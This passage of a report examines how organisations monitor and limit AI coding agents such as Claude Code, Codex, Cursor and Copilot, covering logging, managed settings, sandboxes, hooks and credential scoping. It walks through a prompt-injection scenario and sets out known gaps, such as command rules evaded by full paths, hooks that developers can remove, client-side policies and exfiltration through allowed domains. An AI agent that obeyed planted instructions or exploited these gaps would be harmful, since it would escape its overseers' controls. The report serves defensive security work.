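The last gap follows from the decision not to log prompts. The company made a different choice for Claude Code. *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* (Niemi, 2026) describes a system that uses the activity records Claude Code can export, and its sample settings turn on logging of the text of users' prompts. The company may not use those settings on its own staff, but an engineer there who had been told that Cursor's log leaves out conversations could be surprised to learn that Claude Code's might include them.

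| Record | Shell commands | Prompts | Link to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic's hooks for Cursor | Yes | No | Name and email address |
| Niemi's sample settings for Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Email address |
| Claude Code's export with its default content settings | No | Length only | Email address, if the developer signs in with a Claude account |

The last row could mislead a security team. Anthropic leaves the export of events off until a company configures it, and even then the default settings omit what the agent passed to its tools, so the company would learn that the agent had used the shell but not which command it ran. If developers connect with a plain API key or through Amazon's cloud, the events identify only the installation, and the company has to add the developers' names itself. A developer can also switch off the export unless managed settings lock it.

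Niemi explains that Claude Code's export records how each tool use was approved, whether by a saved setting, a hook, a user who approved it once, or a user who chose "always allow". The Cursor log, as described, lacks this information. A company could use these records to calculate what share of its agents' commands a person had approved, which is the figure a CISO who trusts permission prompts most needs. No company appears to have published that figure.

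### Companies that don't sell monitoring

Elastic sells the database that holds its logs, so its article is also an advertisement. Few companies outside that business have published anything comparable, and none appears to have published agent counts from before and after it started looking. Three accounts come closest to doing so.

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, sends 14 types of event from Claude Code to a monitoring service. Like Elastic, it says it never captures prompts, and it also leaves out what the agent passes to its tools. But it stores transcripts of whole sessions under scrambled usernames, and has a smaller AI model read each one for signs that Claude lacked a tool or kept failing. The scrambling offers limited protection, since a transcript can easily reveal who wrote it. Intercom doesn't say how many agents it found or how many findings were unexpected. A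 search of programmers' laptops alone could have missed the five heaviest users of one Claude tool, which queries live company data, because according to Intercom none of them were engineers.

Mercari, an online marketplace, says it tracks employees' trials of new AI tools and receives an alert if someone accidentally exposes an in-house MCP server to the internet. Tracking trials works for tools people announce, but a developer who installs an agent without calling it a trial could go unnoticed. Mercari doesn't say how often that happens.

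Kaur's *What It Took to Actually Govern Claude Code Across Our Engineering Team* is the most detailed of the three. A security audit at the company found that more than 60 engineers were using Claude Code with essentially no oversight. The company had carefully set up corporate logins for Claude's website, but the engineers connected Claude Code with API keys, some of them personal, so the login controls never applied. When someone left, the company had to work out which machine held the key.

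When the company searched, it found three code repositories with settings that redirected Claude Code's traffic to a different address. Developers had added the settings for harmless tests, but the settings would also have redirected the traffic of anyone else who used those projects. The company also found two automated jobs that skipped permission prompts. Kaur admits that the company still doesn't control contractors' laptops, so it has to trust contractors to follow its rules. Kaur's figures are the best public ones on what companies find in such a search, but they may not be independent. Kaur doesn't name the company and recommends one supplier's products throughout.

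Vendors have published more. Microsoft wants to combine signals from laptops, code repositories, editors and network gateways into a single catalogue of its own MCP servers. It calls this a "goal state" but says that unknown servers are already declining, without giving a number. According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Anthropic sends every agent action to its central security log and has moved its programmers' work to remote machines, partly because it can see more there than on laptops. Wright and Rahic's *Claude Code Observability at Scale* describes how Bindplane used the product it sells to monitor its own staff's agents.

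These companies already had the tools and an audience of customers, so they were well placed to write about their searches. A retailer that found 200 unknown agents would gain little from saying so. The published accounts therefore show that these searches can work, but they are a poor guide to what a typical company would find.

### Employees' objections

A log of an agent's actions also records its user's working day. Elastic acknowledges this and compares the data to records of the websites employees visit, which are useful in total but sensitive for any one person. Before the rollout, it published an internal page that explained what it would collect, who could search the data and why. Employees then asked about unusual cases, and there was "no pushback on the premise".

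That is the security team's own account of how colleagues reacted to its project. Engineers who disliked the idea may have kept quiet, particularly if they could not refuse. Some developers at Kaur's company did complain, but about rules that broke legitimate work by stopping Claude Code from reading certain files. Developers notice immediately when they are blocked, but they may not see the drawbacks of being recorded until someone uses the record against an employee.

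Developers would have some reason to worry about that. One of Elastic's dashboards shows activity by user. Anthropic suggests alerts for unusually high use by particular people, and refers companies to a guide that uses the same exported data for productivity reports. A manager could use a security log to judge who works hardest without collecting any new data. Elastic restricts who can read its log, which helps protect against this, but the company could later lift the restriction.

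If monitoring feels like surveillance, the security team may also end up with a log that covers only the developers who don't mind it. A developer who doesn't want every command recorded can switch to a personal account or to an agent without hooks, and Snyk found that many developers already have more than one AI coding tool.

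## How organisations have limited what agents can do

Once a company knows which agents its developers run, it can limit them in several ways. The controls differ in what has to go right for them to work. A written rule depends on developers following it, while a server that rejects unreviewed code works even if the agent follows planted instructions and the developer approves the command.

### Written rules and instructions to the model

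Written rules are the most common control. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 31% of organisations relied mainly on employees to follow them. Careful developers can follow a rule such as "never run an agent without permission prompts", and the company can discipline those who break it, but the rule doesn't limit what an agent is able to do on the laptop.

A company can also give the model instructions. Claude Code loads a file called `CLAUDE.md` in every session, and Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* says a company can install one that developers cannot exclude. Clinton writes that Anthropic's security team keeps its secure-coding guidelines in these files and updates them when an agent discovers a new class of bug. The guidelines may well improve the code, but instructions are a weak way to contain an agent because they only influence what the model proposes. Cursor's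 *Security and Privacy Hardening* likewise tells companies to treat Team Rules, Cursor's equivalent, as suggestions and to pair them with firmer controls.

### Claude Code's managed settings

Managed settings are firmer because the agent's client enforces them, whatever the model outputs. An administrator writes them in a file with the same format as a developer's own settings, and Claude Code gives the administrator's file precedence. Anthropic's example, only a few lines long, stops the agent's file tools from reading `.env` and a folder of secrets, turns off bypass mode, and makes Claude Code ignore permission rules that the company did not set.

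The table shows the settings that matter most for shell access.

| What the company sets | Effect on the laptop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Developers cannot switch off all review | Auto mode remains available unless the company also sets `disableAutoMode` |
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Claude Code ignores the allow rules that developers have saved | It ignores their deny rules too, so the company has to supply its own |
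| `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` | Only the company's list of approved MCP servers counts | If the company has not written a list, every server it has not blocked can load |
| `sandbox.enabled`, plus two settings that close the fallbacks | Shell commands run inside the sandbox | Developers can still exempt particular commands in their own settings |

The first two settings deal with habits Anthropic found among its users: starting sessions in bypass mode and saving rules that amount to nearly full shell access. Under this policy, new sessions would have some form of review. The saved rules would have no effect, so the company would not have to find them or persuade anyone to delete them.

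A company can put the policy on a laptop in two main ways. It can use device-management software to install the policy in a place that only an administrator can change, or an owner of the company's Claude account can enter the policy in Anthropic's web console. Claude Code then fetches it from the console at startup and every hour. The second method doesn't require device management, but Anthropic calls it "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a laptop that the company does not manage, a developer can bypass this control without administrator rights.

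A policy installed on the device is harder to change, but many developers are administrators of their own machines. Anthropic acknowledges that these developers can edit the policy, and notes that device-management software can restore the original on a schedule.

A security team can also end up with a weaker policy than it thinks it has:

- Console settings follow the login. An API key from Anthropic's developer platform belongs to a separate organisation, so a session that uses one does not receive them. At Kaur's company, where engineers connected Claude Code with API keys, a console policy could have missed most of the people it was for. A file on their laptops would have reached them.
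- Claude Code normally uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy, and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose a company requires the sandbox through a file on each laptop, and a colleague later adds one unrelated setting in the console. The laptops could lose the sandbox requirement, and Claude Code would show no warning unless someone ran its status command.
- If a laptop has never received the console policy and the fetch fails, Claude Code usually starts without it. A company can make Claude Code refuse to start instead, but then nobody can use it while Anthropic's server is unreachable.

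Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, which covers Copilot, suggests testing a policy by asking the agent to do something harmless that the policy should block and seeing whether it happens. This is a sensible check for any of these products.

### Why a rule about `curl` does not control the network

Anthropic's sample policy for the console includes a rule that blocks `curl`, a program an agent could use to send files out. Anthropic warns that the rule matches `curl` as Claude usually writes it, but not when a command gives the program's full file path or starts it through another shell.

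Better matching would not solve the problem, because many other programs can connect to the internet, and the text of a command does not show where they will connect. Anthropic points out that blocking Claude Code's web-fetching tool still leaves every web address within reach if the agent may run shell commands. Even `npm test` can open a connection if the project's test script does.

A network control has to act on the connection. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox have no direct route to the network. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a small program on the laptop that checks the name of each destination against a list, whichever program opened the connection. A company can lock the list so that developers cannot add to it.

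The proxy does not normally look inside encrypted traffic, so it cannot tell whether an agent is downloading data or stealing it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can allow data to be stolen. Most programmers need GitHub, so many companies will have to accept this gap or inspect the traffic with their own proxy.

### Hooks that block commands

A blocking hook applies the company's own logic to the full text of a command, and can block it, approve it or force a permission prompt. In Claude Code, a hook's approval does not override a deny rule. Clinton writes that some of Anthropic's customers use a hook to require a security review, while Anthropic itself relies on an instruction to the agent and a later check.

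Developers may be able to remove hooks that restrict agents. In the Cursor forum thread *Company wide*, Aidan_Do1 asked for a company-wide list of commands that an agent could never run without approval. One reply suggested hooks, but another user objected that developers could disable a hook stored on their own machine. Cursor lets companies distribute hooks centrally, but Elastic found that developers with administrator rights could still remove them.

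A company also has to decide what happens when a hook crashes. Cursor advises setting critical hooks to "fail closed", so that a crash blocks the action. Elastic's hooks instead let the action proceed. That is reasonable for logging, but if a team copies such a hook and adds a blocking rule, a crash may let through actions the rule should block.

Like a permission rule, a hook checks a command before it runs. It can use more sophisticated logic than text matching, but it cannot reliably determine everything a script will do.

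### What a required sandbox changes

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs. Anthropic recommends that companies use three settings together. One turns the sandbox on, another stops Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, and the third prevents the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. Without the second setting, if a Linux laptop lacks a component the sandbox needs, commands run without the sandbox.

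Claude Code's sandbox protects most of a developer's files from deletion by letting commands write only to the project and a few other folders. By default, though, those commands can read almost the whole disk, which leaves keys exposed to theft, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. The company has to specify the SSH folder, the cloud credentials and anything else it wants to hide. It also needs matching permission rules, because the agent's own file tools work outside the sandbox, as do hooks and MCP servers that run on the laptop.

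Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic explains that an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, while an agent that can write anywhere could change system files and escape the sandbox.

If an agent had installed a package infected with the August worm inside a sandbox, the sandbox would have restricted the worm's install script too. The script could not have added settings files to other projects on the laptop, and Claude Code's sandbox also blocks commands from changing the agent and VS Code settings in the current project. The worm could still have read any credentials that the company had forgotten to list as blocked. The sandbox would not have applied if the developer had run the same installation command in an ordinary terminal.

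Claude Code's sandbox does not run directly on Windows, so a company that requires it has to move its Windows developers into a container or WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine. Moving them to WSL 2 could remove two other controls, because the company's Windows policy for Claude Code does not apply there by default, and EDR on the Windows side cannot monitor the processes there. Anthropic provides a setting that extends the Windows policy to WSL 2, and advises companies to ask their EDR supplier about monitoring software for the Linux side.

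### Separate machines

A virtual machine or cloud workspace can contain the whole agent, including the file tools, MCP servers and hooks that a command sandbox does not cover. The developer's browser sessions and personal keys are not on that machine unless someone puts them there.

Anthropic has moved its own programming to remote virtual machines, where agents can connect only to approved destinations. Planted instructions might still lead an agent to try to send data out, but Clinton says it could do so only through a few monitored services. He calls the move "relatively painless" but gives no figures on its cost or on any attacks it stopped. He also notes that companies used remote coding mainly to protect intellectual property before they used it to contain agents, so some already have the machines they need.

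The agent still has access to the source code because it has to work on it. Anthropic warns that anything the agent can read can leak through any outbound access, and that an agent with a writable copy of a project can damage it. A policy file on the laptop does not apply to sessions in Anthropic's cloud, so a company that uses both has to set the policy in both places.

According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a company can restrict Codex to reading files on laptops while allowing it to change them on approved development machines. This can give developers a reason to move their work to the approved machines. Codex matches those machines by name, which OpenAI says does not prove a machine's identity.

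### Limits on the credentials

The strongest controls are on the servers the laptop connects to. If a token grants only read access to a repository, the server rejects any push made with it, whether the push comes from an agent, malware or the developer. A code-hosting site can also block direct changes to the main branch and require a second person's approval.

Limits on what an agent can do are easiest to set when the agent has one job. The agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents has its own account, which can only read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels. It could not deploy a fix itself, but its permission to post let it ask another agent to push one. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach, and that they should restrict access and actions without relying on instructions to the model.

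A coding agent on a laptop is harder to restrict because it normally uses the developer's login, and the developer must be able to upload code. A company can still issue tokens that cover one project and expire quickly. Cursor recommends this approach for its cloud agents, which can use short-lived tokens for cloud services instead of permanent keys.

Claude Code's sandbox can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved sites. A command that prints the placeholder or sends it elsewhere reveals nothing useful. This depends on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic on the laptop. On a Mac, it works for credentials in environment variables but not for those in files, which the sandbox blocks access to instead. An agent can still misuse the credential at an approved site, for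 instance by deleting a repository.

### One laptop, before and after

Suppose a developer uses Claude Code on a Mac in bypass mode, with no sandbox. An SSH key is stored in its usual folder without a passphrase, and the developer's GitHub login allows changes to every project the team owns. The agent reads a documentation page that contains planted instructions and follows them.

The company then turns off bypass mode and requires the sandbox. It blocks the SSH folder for both shell commands and file tools, and limits both commands and the web-fetching tool to GitHub and the npm registry. It requires the developer's approval for every `git push`, replaces the login with a token for one project, and has GitHub refuse direct changes to the main branch. The developer does not exempt any commands.

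| What the agent tries | Before | After | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH key | Succeeds | The sandbox blocks shell commands, and a permission rule blocks the file tools | An MCP server on the laptop could read the key |
| Send data to an attacker's server | Succeeds | The sandbox's proxy refuses the connection | Data could leave through GitHub or npm |
| Push harmful code to the main version | Succeeds | Claude Code asks the developer, and GitHub refuses the change in any case | The code could reach a separate branch and wait for a careless reviewer |
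| Delete the developer's files | Succeeds anywhere the developer can delete | The sandbox blocks commands from deleting files outside the project | Work in the project that the developer has not uploaded could be lost |

Turning off bypass mode by itself would only have sent these actions to the developer or to auto mode's classifier, and either can approve a dangerous command. The sandbox provides most of the protection on the laptop, but only because the company specified the folder and the sites. For the push, GitHub's refusal matters more than the prompt, because the prompt depends on the text of the command and on a developer who may have approved dozens of others that day.

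Every control in the table lets the agent work inside the project, so it can also write harmful code there. If the developer later runs that code in an ordinary terminal, the code has all the developer's permissions. The sandbox has then delayed the danger, and the company is relying on somebody to read the code before it runs.

These changes also inconvenience the developer. On a Mac, `git` cannot upload code over SSH from inside the sandbox, so the project has to switch to HTTPS, the other common method.

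### The equivalents in Codex, Cursor and Copilot

The other three products offer similar controls but differ in what a company can enforce and how its rules combine with rules set by other people. The table is based on the makers' documentation, including GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* for Copilot.

| Product | Preventing actions without review | Requiring the sandbox | How rules combine |
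|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Separate settings turn off bypass mode and auto mode | Yes, except directly on Windows | Developers can add allow rules unless the company permits only its own |
| Codex | The company lists the approval and sandbox modes it permits | Yes, by leaving full access off the list | The most restrictive command rule wins |
| Cursor | Company-wide on the Enterprise plan | Company-wide on the Enterprise plan | A project's file can add to a list of pre-approved commands that the company installs |
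| Copilot | Separate settings turn off bypass mode and review by an AI model | Yes, and it can cover MCP servers | A command skips the prompt only if every applicable allow list permits it |

Cursor's way of combining rules is the most worrying of the four. Cursor says a company can install a file of pre-approved commands on each laptop, and a file in a project can extend that list. The August worm spread partly by adding settings files to projects, so a company should be cautious about any permission that a project's own files can grant. Smaller customers have less choice, because only Cursor's most expensive plan lets a company enforce sandbox and automatic-running settings for all its users.

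A company can forbid Codex to read certain files, but on Windows the rule covers only the agent's file tools and not its shell commands. Codex also starts without the company's cloud policy if it cannot fetch the policy and has no valid saved copy. By contrast, a company can make Copilot block or restrict its features until it has fetched a fresh policy.

GitHub introduced Copilot's controls in stages. *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) announced on July 1 that the central settings file was available to all GitHub enterprise cloud customers. The file applied to VS Code and Copilot's terminal version, but it did not cover the separate Copilot app until July 27. GitHub (2026) then described any client outside the policy as a gap where a developer could run a command that the company would normally restrict. In VS Code, the detailed command rules apply only to sessions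 that use a newer component called Agent Host.

Each maker's policy controls only its own agents. Microsoft therefore disables the Claude and Codex integrations in VS Code whenever a company applies Copilot's managed settings, because those agents cannot enforce them. An administrator can allow the integrations again, but they then run without Copilot's controls. The restriction covers only VS Code, so a developer can still start Claude Code in a terminal. Snyk found that many developers have more than one AI coding tool, so a company that sets a careful policy for one tool may leave much of the shell access unchanged.

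### What OpenAI does with Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed accounts of how a company limits its own developers' agents. No bank or public body appears to have published anything comparable.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how its staff use Codex. Every session must run in a sandbox, and users cannot override this. Codex can connect to expected sites without asking, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot connect to certain others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin. A second AI model reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox and approves those it rates as low-risk. Developers must sign in through the company's account, and the system's protected password store holds Codex's login details.

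OpenAI also lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval. In its published examples, Codex can view proposed code changes and inspect the systems that run the company's software. These commands only read information, but the information can be sensitive, so their safety depends on what the developer's login can access.

OpenAI says it tracks how often the sandbox blocks a connection or asks for approval, but has not published the numbers. Neither company reports incidents from before and after it introduced its controls. Both sell the agents they describe and employ people who know them unusually well. Their accounts show that engineers can work under these limits, but other companies may find the limits harder to set up.

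### Whether limits remove the agent's value

A coding agent is useful because it can run commands, so tight limits could leave a company paying for little more than autocomplete. Claude Code's documentation gives this objection some support, since most programs that connect directly to a database do not work inside its sandbox, and neither does Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers. Developers can exempt such commands from the sandbox, but exempted commands run with the developer's full access.

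Other limits make the agent more convenient. When the operating system confines a command, Claude Code can run it without asking. According to InventiveHQ's *How to Manage Permissions and Sandboxing in Claude Code*, Anthropic found that this sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands more often when they had seen few prompts, so developers might also give the remaining prompts more attention, though nobody appears to have tested this.

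The 84% figure comes from the company that makes the sandbox, and it measures interruptions, not incidents or finished work. It also dates from before auto mode became the default. Auto mode already removes most prompts, so a company that turns on the sandbox today would probably notice a smaller difference.

There is less evidence on how these limits affect engineers' speed. Clinton reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, so remote machines and restricted networks have evidently not prevented a large increase. But the figure doesn't show whether engineers would have shipped more without the limits, and more code is not necessarily more useful software.

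The objection is therefore strong against blanket restrictions, such as removing the shell or making the agent read-only, but much weaker against limits on things the task does not need. An agent fixing a failing test rarely needs the developer's SSH keys or the right to delete another project. These limits do create ongoing work, because someone has to maintain the lists of permitted sites and exempted commands and respond quickly when a legitimate task fails. If a response takes a week, developers will ask for broad exemptions, and a tired security team may grant them.

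### Bans

A company can avoid much of this work by banning coding agents, though Clinton warns that employees will then use them in secret. Surveys find a lot of unapproved use, but they do not show how much of it happens at companies with a ban, and no published study appears to have compared companies that ban agents with similar ones that allow them. Bans plausibly lead some employees to hide their use, but nobody has shown how common this is or whether the hidden use exceeds the use that bans prevent.

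A ban on agents has little effect unless the company enforces it on developers' laptops. If a company only refuses to pay for agents, developers can use personal accounts. Blocking known agents with device-management software or EDR is harder to get around, but it can miss an agent that a developer has written. Blocking the AI companies' web addresses would stop most agents on the company's network, but it would also stop any chatbots from those companies that other employees are allowed to use.

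Companies can forbid personal accounts and still allow agents. Cursor recommends blocking personal accounts on company laptops through device management, and Anthropic offers a network control that restricts which organisations' accounts people can use. Developers then have a working agent that company policy covers, so they no longer have the main reason to hide one.

A ban can also be limited to the most sensitive code. Cursor's Enterprise customers can keep chosen repositories out of the product. This suits a bank that lets agents work on its website but not on its payment system, as long as developers do not open the payment code in another agent.
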